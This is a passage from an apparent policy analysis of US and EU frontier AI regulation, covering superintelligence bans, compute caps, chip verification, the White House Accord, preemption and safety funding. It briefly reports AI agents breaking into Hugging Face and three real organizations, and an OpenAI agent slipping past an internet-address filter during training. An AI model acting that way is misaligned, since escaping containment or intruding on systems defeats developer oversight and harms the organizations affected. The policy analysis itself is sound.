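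On either reading, the bill would outlaw today's leading models, whatever "superintelligence" means. The sponsors seem to accept this, since they say current models can hack into computers and automate research. Reason objects that the bill would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This objection is weak by itself, because governments ban private stocks of nerve gas without waiting for someone to use them.

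A more serious problem is that the hacking trait, as described, does not specify how capable a model must be, so it could cover a model that can only guess a weak password. The research trait at least includes the word "greatly", though only for acceleration. Congress could fix this by setting a threshold based on what a skilled person can do with ordinary tools, although regulators would then need better tests than they have now.

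The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, defines superintelligence more tightly. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* describes a system that can operate on its own for long periods, match or exceed human cognition across most domains, and potentially modify itself to get around human control. A system would apparently need all three. The stakes are also lower, because the definition is used to determine what the Energy Department assesses, and imprecision is much easier to defend in a testing program than in a criminal law.

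### Recursive self-improvement

According to Reason, Casar said in November that he wanted a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, and he thought some Republicans might support it. His September bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and doesn't define it.

If a lab takes six months to build one generation of models, and each generation cuts the time needed for the next by a third, the following generations take 4, 2.7, 1.8 and 1.2 months. The fifth generation arrives after less than 16 months, compared with 30 at the original pace. Chip shortages and slow experiments would probably interrupt this acceleration, but a regulator might still have only weeks to examine each model.

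The nonprofit evaluator METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speedup to the use of AI in research. The estimate may not apply to research that is harder to specify, such as choosing which problems to work on.

Rep. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who cosponsored the Sanders-Casar bill, plans to introduce the Human Control Over AI Act. Crowell & Moring cite news reports that the act would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal guardrails are in place. It would also make deploying a model that destroys civilian populations a "crime against humanity" and punish AI company employees who deploy unauthorized systems or disable technical safeguards.

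The penalties for employees would probably change more behavior. Prosecutors could bring charges before a disaster, and an engineer told to switch off a monitor would have a personal reason to refuse. But evaluators routinely disable a model's refusals to find out what it can do, so the law would need an exemption for them.

Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat elected to the Senate from Michigan in November, has released a framework that would ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. It also calls for an independent AI safety agency and mandatory reporting of breaches.

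A ban on self-improvement has to set a threshold, but AI's role in AI development has grown gradually, with no obvious point at which to prohibit it. Developers have used AI to write code for years, and by Anthropic's measure, the share of research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August.

Disclosure is the milder option. Rep. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would require companies to disclose recursive self-improvement and submit to audits of it. Sen. Maria Cantwell's framework would make unsafe self-improvement a reportable incident. Reps. George Whitesides (D-Calif.) and Pat Harrigan (R-N.C.) introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would have the government monitor how well frontier systems conduct AI research on their own, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from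 Whitesides's office.

Companies would need a common way to measure how much of their research AI leads. Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's share, and another lab could easily define "leads" differently. More useful disclosures might include how long each generation of models took to build and how much computing power went to experiments that no person had reviewed. Disclosure would not stop development, but Congress needs figures like these before it can set a sensible limit, and it could require them much sooner than it could agree on a ban.

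### Promises and pauses by the companies

Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" on a similar condition, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. A federal law could meet that condition for American companies, but not for foreign ones.

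In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei called for embedded evaluators, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Industry coordination is legally difficult because antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Congress could grant an exemption for safety, with a regulator present when the companies meet.

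Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns.

President Trump told the United Nations on September 22, "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He also said he had told his administration to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its documents. If agencies do, officials and the bill's sponsors will use nearly the same word for very different things. The voluntary accord he signed a week later deals mainly with internal controls and auditing.

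Several companies did stop some work in 2026, as they disclosed in their own posts and as Reuters and other news agencies reported.

| Company | Announced or reported | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 18 | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | August 18 | Its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 |
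| Anthropic | August 31 | Outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
| Meta | September 15 | Release of a Muse model | Delayed |
| OpenAI | By September 25 | All other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards |
| OpenAI | September 28 | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |

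On September 3, Sanders's office said that none of the companies had taken "meaningful steps" to back up their promises to pause, according to MeriTalk. That criticism was too harsh even then, since stopping training is expensive. But most of these pauses covered only particular kinds of work and lasted a few weeks. Each company decided for itself what to stop and when to resume, and outsiders had little way to check.

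### How a government could enforce a limit

Enforcing a cap on training compute requires knowing where the chips are and how they are being used. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, the rate for Nvidia's H100, a run of 10²⁷ operations needs 100,000 chips for almost four months at full speed. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 140 megawatts, enough for a small city, and would be hard to hide. A run of 10²⁵ operations needs only 1,000 chips for the same time, which would draw about 1.4 megawatts and fit in an ordinary commercial building.

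A lower cap is easier to evade. Cloud providers could enforce the Sanders-Casar figure against customers who rent their chips, but a group that owned 1,000 chips could conceal a run much more easily. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper written at MIRI, proposes prohibiting training above 10²⁴ operations. To prevent evasion, it would require governments to monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Sixteen of these chips would take about two years to reach the limit, which would give inspectors time to find them. The monitoring requirement would also cover many universities and small companies.

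President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report any cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, equal to 100,000 of the chips above, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. A cluster that size could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 12 days, while one a fifth as large could do it in two months without anyone having to report the cluster. A register for enforcing a cap would need a much lower threshold.

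Sanders's earlier Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, introduced in March 2026, would stop the construction and upgrading of large AI data centers until Congress passed safety, labor and environmental laws. The Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on each data center and could inspect sites and issue subpoenas, according to congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Local voters have passed dozens of measures restricting data centers, but Landes attributes those votes mainly to concerns about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, so the votes are poor evidence of support for a cap on AI.

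Chips could also help verify their own location. A trusted server sends a chip a coded message, and the chip sends back a signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within four milliseconds of the server's message, the chip is at most 600 kilometers away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in China. The Chip Security Act would require location checks of this kind for exported advanced chips, and Nvidia has announced it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

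A developer in China can rent a chip located in Singapore over the internet. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule on November 16 to deal with rentals through overseas data centers, according to Lau and colleagues.

Inspectors would also have to check how companies used the chips. In one proposal, each chip records fingerprints of the model it is training, and inspectors compare a random sample of those records with the training the company has declared. If a company with 100,000 chips used 1,000 of them for a secret run, a sample of 300 chips would include at least one of the 1,000 about 95 percent of the time. This assumes that the records are hard to fake, which nobody has demonstrated at that scale. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends building hardware testbeds and one fully verifiable data center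 to develop such methods.

| Tool | What existed in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | None; the Sanders-Casar pause is a bill |
| Register of large data centers | None at the federal level since Trump revoked Biden's order; a bill would create public reports |
| Chips that report their location | A company measure by Nvidia; the Chip Security Act is a bill |
| Export controls | In force, with changes under negotiation |
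| Inspection of training runs | None; the methods are still experimental |
| Agreement with China | A channel for AI incidents and a dialogue; no limit on development |

Export controls are the most developed of these tools, but the administration has not used them to slow AI. In December 2025, it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues cite. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. The approved chips could together perform 10²⁶ operations in about 32 hours if each ran at the H100's rate.

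In November, lawmakers circulated language from four chip bills, including the Chip Security Act, to possibly include in the yearly defense bill. The revised AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. The Senate version went to the Banking Committee in April (LegiScan, *AI OVERWATCH Act*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both support adding chip restrictions to the defense bill, so some of them have a better chance of passing soon than any frontier safety bill. The restrictions are still proposals, and they are meant to slow only China.

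Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November. An incident channel might have helped if the agents that attacked Hugging Face had attacked a Chinese company instead. A limit on training would require each side to let the other, or a neutral body, inspect its data centers. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections in 1987, but only after decades of building less intrusive ways to watch each other.

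### The case for a limit

The best argument for a legal limit is that the companies can't easily slow down alone. If Hassabis and Amodei mean what they say, each would rather have everyone slow down than have everyone race, but neither wants to be the only one to stop. A law would remove the risk that a company slows down while its American competitors don't.

Another reason is that rules written for today's models could be nearly irrelevant by the time they apply. Most measures in the House's draft SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it would grow about 23-fold in that time. If it doubles every two months, it would grow about 500-fold.

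Irreplaceable, a group run by Phil Aroneanu, began a seven-figure campaign this month for a halt to all frontier AI development. The campaign is modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Aroneanu told the Associated Press that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws.

Some mistakes also can't be corrected. Courts can order compensation for the victims of a data breach, but they can't restore human control over a system that has permanently escaped it. Even a small chance of losing control this way could justify a long delay.

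### Rivals, secret labs and the end of a pause

Opponents argue that an American pause would give China the lead. Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models, which were an estimated four to eight months behind the best closed models at the end of 2025. If a foreign rival with that lag kept its usual pace during a 12-month American pause, it would finish four to eight months ahead of the paused companies. But some of its progress comes from distilling American models and copying published methods, so the rival would probably slow down too. Strict chip controls would slow it further. The argument is strong against a long pause without export controls, but weaker if the pause is short and chip exports are restricted.

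Secret training is a danger at home too. Twenty-year prison sentences would deter large companies, because any of the hundreds of people involved in a project might report it. But as AI systems take over research, fewer people will need to know about a project, so whistleblowers will become a less reliable safeguard just as a ban becomes more important.

A pause on training could also lead to a sudden jump in AI ability when it ends. If the world's AI compute kept growing at the rate Kumar and Manning project, developers could come out of a two-year pause with about 17 times as much compute as before, and the jump might be larger than any that regulators had seen. A cap on training compute that rose by a fixed amount every few months would avoid this and give regulators regular chances to stop raising it.

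The hardest question about slowing development is whether anyone would use the time well. OpenAI restarted its largest planned reinforcement learning run on August 28, after strengthening its controls. On September 20, according to the Press Trust of India, one of its agents got past a filter on internet addresses during a training run and queried an outside chatbot. A few weeks was evidently not enough time to fix containment. Researchers can do much safety work on existing models, but the Sanders-Casar bill could obstruct some of it, because a model that greatly speeds up safety research also speeds up AI research. The sponsors' summary of the bill doesn't mention funding for safety research.

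The bill would end its pause once the new department had written rules and set up a review process. A president who disliked the law could leave the department unstaffed, so the pause never ended, or approve weak rules within a month. Congress could instead require developers to show specific results before resuming, such as containing a model while independent experts help it try to escape. Developers could fail that test for a long time, but the length of the pause would then depend on their progress in safety.

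## Who writes and enforces the rules

The effect of a frontier AI rule depends heavily on who writes and enforces it. Companies, states, the federal government and the EU all have some claim to do so, but their current powers differ greatly.

| Rule-maker | What it can compel in early December 2026 | Largest penalty | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies, by agreement | Nothing; signatories of the White House Accord make promises | None | Each company can stop its own |
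| US states | Safety frameworks, public reports and incident reports; audits in Illinois from 2028 | $1 million per violation in California; $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois | Only through a court, under older laws |
| US federal government | No duties specific to frontier AI | None specific to frontier AI | No frontier statute; older powers such as export controls |
| European Union | Documents, access for testing, and repairs | 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Can restrict or recall a model within the EU |

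### The White House Accord, clause by clause

The chief executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI signed the Accord on September 29, and Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, did not sign.

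The accord is one page long, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. The accord's premise is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and the companies agree to four layers of controls and audits.

Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developer intends) during training and deployment. The text lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats but omits nuclear and radiological weapons, which the FRONTIER Act covers. Companies also promise that their models will not break into technical systems or use them in ways nobody intended. The July attack on Hugging Face would have broken this promise. It is the easiest promise to check because a break-in either happens or doesn't, and it covers training,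 unlike rules that apply only at release.

An internal team checks that the controls are "operating as intended" and that someone fixes any problems. The text gives this team no authority to halt a training run or delay a release.

An outside auditor or evaluator also checks whether the controls work as intended, so a filter designed to catch half of all dangerous requests would pass if it caught half. The Accord does not specify a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so six auditors could apply six different standards.

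An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them. How much the committee adds depends on who controls the board. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, for example, so he could replace directors who pressed him too hard.

The companies also agree to meet to develop standards, and they accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The text quoted in press accounts contains no deadline, penalty or duty to publish anything. Trump has called the Accord "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

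A regulator might still be able to enforce parts of it. Federal law bars companies from deceiving consumers, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against a signatory that advertised an outside audit it never had. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can impose an order and seek fines if the company violates it.

Republican leaders have supported self-policing. Two weeks before the signing, House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

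Private agreements tend to favor the companies that officials invite to take part. In August, the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others about reviewing frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that smaller labs were unhappy that the resulting rules stayed private. In September, a coalition asked the administration to publish the framework so that lawmakers could draw on it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

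The Accord may be most useful as a first draft of a statute. Congress could write the four layers into law and add publication requirements and fines. The six companies would find it awkward to oppose duties they have already called "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone".

The administration is still deciding what to do next. On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about February 1, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

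### What the EU can do

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to take four kinds of action against the maker of a general-purpose model. No American regulator has these powers.

- It can demand documents and information.
- It can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents don't settle whether the company has complied or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can ask for access through a programming interface or to the source code.
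- It can require the company to comply with the law or reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- It can impose fines. A company that gives misleading answers or refuses to let evaluators in faces the same maximum as one that breaks the underlying rules.

The Commission can keep a model off the European market, but it can't delete copies that people have downloaded or stop the developer from running the model in California. The AI Act also generally exempts testing before a model goes on the market, so the Commission might have struggled to act on the Hugging Face break-in.

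As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or restricted a model under these powers. Requests for information need not become public, so it may have been more active than outsiders can tell. Its enforcement of a related law, the Digital Services Act, suggests that fines take years. It opened a case against the social network X under that law in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later.

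The Commission also has political reasons to move slowly. Trump threatened trade retaliation in September 2025 after it fined Google nearly €3 billion in an antitrust case, and most leading frontier developers are American. The AI Office had a little over 125 staff in 2025, and it promotes European AI as well as supervising developers. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

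The powers give the Commission leverage in private even when it doesn't use them, because a company that might face an evaluation has a reason to answer questions properly. But this leverage will fade if companies conclude that the Commission won't act.

### The fight over state laws

In the United States, the main dispute is over preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters had tried to save the moratorium by offering to shorten it to five years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

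The administration then tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. It also denied states with "onerous" laws some of the leftover money from a $42 billion federal broadband program. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). He is right that an executive order can't displace a state statute by itself, so the task force can only ask a court to strike one down.

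Lawsuits can put pressure on a state even without a ruling. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. In May, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a version based on notices. EPIC said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements.

On March 20, 2026, the White House published a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would displace state AI laws. The framework proposed no new regulator, according to a machine-written summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). In July, the FTC sought comment on a policy statement under which some state AI laws would be invalid to the extent they conflict with federal regulation. EPIC disputes the agency's authority to do that.

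The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. It would "federalize" the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to a document from Trahan's office quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also have displaced a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the current floor into a ceiling.

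The word "development" was also hard to apply. A state law on how companies offer chatbots would probably have survived, but the Future of Privacy Forum warned that a law requiring changes to a chatbot's training might not have.

The Institute for Law & AI said that Congress should not pass the June draft as written, partly because of its preemption clause. After seven weeks of feedback, the sponsors narrowed that clause for the FRONTIER Act. In July, the institute's senior research fellow Charlie Bullock called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he still wanted changes, according to Capitol Releases.

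The July clause would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, regulate companies that deploy AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. The sponsors' summary, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as targets.

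The clause is still broader than it looks. Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, it has four weaknesses:

- It has no expiry date, although the June freeze would have ended after three years.
- It appears to take effect on enactment, while large developers would have a year to write their first federal framework. For that year, California might be unable to enforce its framework requirement and no federal one would apply.
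- Its section on incident reporting covers any "AI model" and developers of any size, but the federal reporting duty covers only frontier developers. Read literally, a state could not require a small developer to report the theft of its model's weights, even though federal law wouldn't require it either.
- It doesn't explain what makes an obligation "new". A state could argue that a law already in force isn't new, though the sponsors clearly meant to displace such laws.

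Trahan's November summary changes the clause to a floor, so state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) raises the question of whether that would leave companies with the same patchwork as now. It is also hard to decide which law is more protective. New York can fine a company up to $3 million for a repeat violation, while the July federal bill allows up to $1 million a day. New York's maximum is higher for a one-day repeat violation, but a 30-day violation could cost a company $30 million under the federal bill.

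Federal medical privacy rules have handled a similar problem for more than two decades. They leave in place state privacy provisions that are "more stringent", define that phrase, and apply the test to individual provisions instead of whole laws. The revised bill could do the same.

### One national rule or many state ones

Supporters of a single national rule argue that biological attacks and runaway models cross state lines. They add that states lack the classified information and technical staff to judge these dangers. If California's rules are the strictest, companies may follow them everywhere, even though people in other states never voted for the legislators who wrote them. During an emergency, a company might have to send different reports to three states while still trying to contain the incident.

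The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group, estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that depends on the group's own assumptions. The group counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but only a few concern catastrophic risks from frontier models. The estimate therefore provides little evidence about the cost of the three frontier laws, which closely resemble one another.

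The first argument for state experiments is that Congress has yet to pass a frontier AI law. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the June draft closely tracked the state laws, so federal lawmakers have already learned from them. States can also try different approaches. A few years of incident reports could show whether the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois produces earlier warnings than California's 15 days or just less detailed reports. Illinois will have evidence on mandatory audits starting in 2028.

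States could also enforce the law if federal officials chose not to. The July bill would let state attorneys general who opt in sue for federal penalties, which is a good compromise because it keeps one set of rules but allows many enforcers. However, under the bill's section on verification, a state's suit would pause if the Justice Department sued over the same violations. An administration friendly to a company could file a weak case and settle it, leaving the state with little to pursue.

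A federal floor seems better than a ceiling for now. Courts already set aside state rules that make it impossible to comply with federal law, so a floor would not expose companies to contradictory duties. That could change if Congress passed a demanding law and an agency enforced it for several years. Sen. Maria Cantwell, likely the next chair of the Commerce Committee, opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak, according to Roll Call.

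### Which federal agency

Lawmakers have proposed at least six homes for frontier AI oversight.

| Agency | Main proposal | Relevant expertise | Main weakness | Power it would have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, through a new Under Secretary | FRONTIER Act | Model testers at CAISI, already in the department | Also promotes the industry | Rules, licenses and emergency orders |
| NIST, which is part of Commerce | Stop Rogue AI Act | Measurement and technical standards | No history of policing companies | Mostly voluntary standards |
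| Department of Homeland Security | AI Kill Switch Act | Cyber incidents and infrastructure | Little experience testing models | Shutdown orders |
| National Security Agency | American AI Security Act; Secure AI Development Act | Hacking and classified threats | Works in secret | Review before release |
| Energy Department | AI Risk Evaluation Act | Nuclear weapons and supercomputers | Less experience with commercial software | Compulsory testing program |
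| New department | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Would have to hire it | Slow to set up | Approval of models and removal of dangerous abilities |

According to Roll Call, Trahan prefers Commerce because the work there would be "out in the open", while a security agency would hide it from the public. Openness matters when an agency decides whether companies can sell a product. But most of the hacking and weapons expertise is in the agencies she wants to avoid.

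Under the American AI Security Act, the Commerce Department would write the rules in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA, and the NSA would examine the models, according to MeriTalk. This division seems sensible if Commerce must publish its reasons for each decision. Officials can disclose the standard they applied while keeping dangerous test results secret.

Keeping the regulator independent is a harder problem. Commerce promotes sales of American technology abroad and also controls its export, and these goals conflict. According to Lau and colleagues, House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions in a suspected chip-smuggling case. The department says it followed proper procedure. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote.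 The bill gives the Under Secretary no fixed term, so an official who displeased the Secretary could be dismissed within a day. Congress could require Senate confirmation for the appointment and written reasons for any dismissal.

A new agency could avoid Commerce's conflict of interest, but its independence might not last. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010 with a director whom the president could remove only for cause. The Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2020. In February 2025, the bureau's acting director told staff to stop most of their work. The department that Sanders and Casar propose would be more exposed from the start, since the president can remove a cabinet secretary at will.

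No choice of agency can fully protect a regulator from a hostile president. Duties that apply automatically, such as publishing frameworks and reporting incidents, are safer than those that depend on an agency's approval. Enforcement by state attorneys general also helps, because they do not answer to the president.

### Proposals written by the companies

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law in June 2026, and Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress. The companies have good reason to be involved, since they know more than anyone else about how frontier models fail.

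Outside readers have found the proposals useful but uneven. Khan found that OpenAI's blueprint relied on tests that did not exist. Anthropic's draft, as Baker Botts describes it, is more concrete, but its power to stop a model would apply only to risks of catastrophic harm. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations. None of those incidents came close to the draft's threshold.

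Both companies also have ties to political spending on AI regulation. Brockman helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes many state AI rules and campaigned against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. A company can sincerely want regulation and still prefer rules that suit its own business. One way to check a company's draft law is to ask which of the company's past releases or tests it would have delayed, and which past incidents the company would have had to report.

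## Public funding for guardrail research

Enforcing frontier AI rules will depend on guardrails that have already been invented and tested. Some researchers and policy groups therefore want governments to fund guardrail research as well as regulate developers. A few want public spending on it to be comparable to spending on capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful.

Advocates of public funding argue that lawmakers can require only guardrails that exist, and that markets underfund safety work that benefits everyone. They add that the companies best placed to do this work have a conflict of interest because they also sell the systems. They conclude that governments should fund the research generously. The premises support some public funding but don't establish how much.

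### Why companies might do too little

Watney (2023), a co-founder of the Institute for Progress, told a House committee in *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding Go the Furthest?* that "governance is downstream of technological feasibility." One of his examples was the theft of model weights. Confidential computing could keep weights encrypted during training and use, so a thief would need physical access to the machines. The techniques are immature and usually make computing much less efficient. If research solved these problems, the government could demand much better security from every large developer.

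Rules can sometimes push an industry to invent technology it lacks. In 1970, Congress ordered carmakers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by about 90 percent within roughly five years, before the industry had a device that could do it. Congress and regulators later extended the deadlines, but catalytic converters were on most new American cars by 1975. The rule worked because anyone with the right instrument could measure tailpipe emissions. No such instrument exists for most of the dangers of frontier AI, so a strict rule would give developers few clear targets. Developing ways to measure those dangers therefore seems the best first use of public money.

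Markets can underfund guardrail research even when its benefits exceed its cost. Suppose a reliable way to detect deception in a model would cost $30 million to develop and would be worth $20 million to each of five developers. Together they would gain $100 million, but none would pay for it alone, and each would prefer to wait for a rival to publish it. The public would also benefit without paying.

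Companies will do safety work that customers pay for, such as fixing a chatbot that gives bad customer service, according to *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists (Kraprayoon, 2025). Kraprayoon expects them to neglect three other areas. Understanding why models develop unexpected abilities takes costly basic research with little immediate return. Protecting data centers from hostile states takes years, and companies may not coordinate without a clear sign of demand. When agents from several companies cause a failure together, it may be unclear who is liable, so nobody has much reason to prevent it.

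Companies do publish some safety research. According to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024), a Georgetown University study found Google and Microsoft among the biggest contributors. Safety made up about 2 percent of AI papers worldwide, 5 percent of American ones and 1 percent of Chinese ones, though the number of safety papers published each year more than quadrupled between 2017 and 2022. Papers are a rough measure, since companies never publish much of their work, and the big companies have published less since ChatGPT came out.

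Companies that study the safety of their own AI have a conflict of interest, because finding a serious flaw may delay the product that pays for the research. Anthropic has done more than most developers to limit this problem. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, and trustees with no financial stake can generally elect a majority of its board, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It filed the statement in October, ahead of a share sale that could raise as much as $100 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

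The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as playing down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and says the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees. A document that lawyers write for investors is a poor guide to what a company would do in a crisis. Still, shareholders who pay a high price will expect a return.

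The staff of AI developers know the models best and have done much of the useful work on filters and monitors. A conflict of interest is more likely to affect which questions they study, for how long, and what they publish than to make their findings wrong.

### Who is asking, and for what

The best-known request for such funding is in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which *Science* published in May 2024. The paper calls on major technology companies and public funders to give "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" to safety and ethical use. Its signatories include the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

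Under the paper's proposal, each funder would set aside a third of its own AI research budget, so a government that spends $3 billion a year would set aside $1 billion, however much OpenAI spends. The money would cover a wide field, including bias, reliability and defenses against AI-assisted attacks. The paper describes a third as "comparable to" what funders spend on capabilities, which is true if another third goes to something else. If all the rest went to capabilities, funders would spend twice as much on capabilities as on this research.

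The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) is an earlier proposal for a national project. Under it, the government would bring together the heads of the leading labs to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety rules. The government would also build data centers cut off from outside networks, and the riskiest models could be trained only there. Academics would get facilities for studying how large models work internally, and agencies would get a secure cloud for their own models.

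The think tank estimates the project would cost several billion dollars, compared with about $24 billion in today's money for the original Manhattan Project. The new project would train models more powerful than companies could profitably build, to see their dangers years early. It would therefore also advance AI capabilities, and a spy who got into one of its data centers could steal a model that nobody would otherwise have built.

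*Independent AGI Safety Companies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that governments fund companies that work only on guardrails and are barred from building artificial general intelligence (AGI). The companies would develop test environments, automatic shutdown triggers and tools for reading a model's reasoning. A charter like a central bank's would protect them from political interference. They could also audit AI projects, require fixes and block releases.

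Letting one company both design a shutdown trigger and certify AI systems would create a new conflict of interest, because the company would have a reason to favor systems that use its trigger. Governments could avoid this by funding the research in one body and giving the power to block releases to another. The proposal describes safety work as costing only a fraction of AGI research budgets, so it doesn't ask for equal funding.

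In *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, Lee compares about $800 billion in US military spending with an estimated $100 million for AI safety, a ratio of 8,000 to 1. Lee argues that if the military is guarding against dangers equal to an 8 percent chance of catastrophe this century, a government content with that ratio must put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 0.001 percent. In surveys, experts and forecasters put it between roughly 2 and 12 percent.

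Readers objected that budgets should depend on what additional money would achieve, and that nobody knows how to turn money into AI safety. Lee replied that even a 50 percent chance that the money works would only halve its effectiveness, which can't justify a ratio in the thousands. This is a fair reason to spend more, but one reader's answer, "Concrete plans translate into a budget," is the better guide to how much more, because an agency can't tell from a risk estimate which projects to fund.

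| Proposal | Form | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | A share of every funder's AI research budget | At least one third |
| Foundation for American Innovation | National project with government data centers | Several billion dollars |
| *Independent AGI Safety Companies* | Government-funded companies barred from building AGI | A fraction of AGI research budgets |
| Lee | Safety budget in line with the military budget | Not fixed, but far above present spending |
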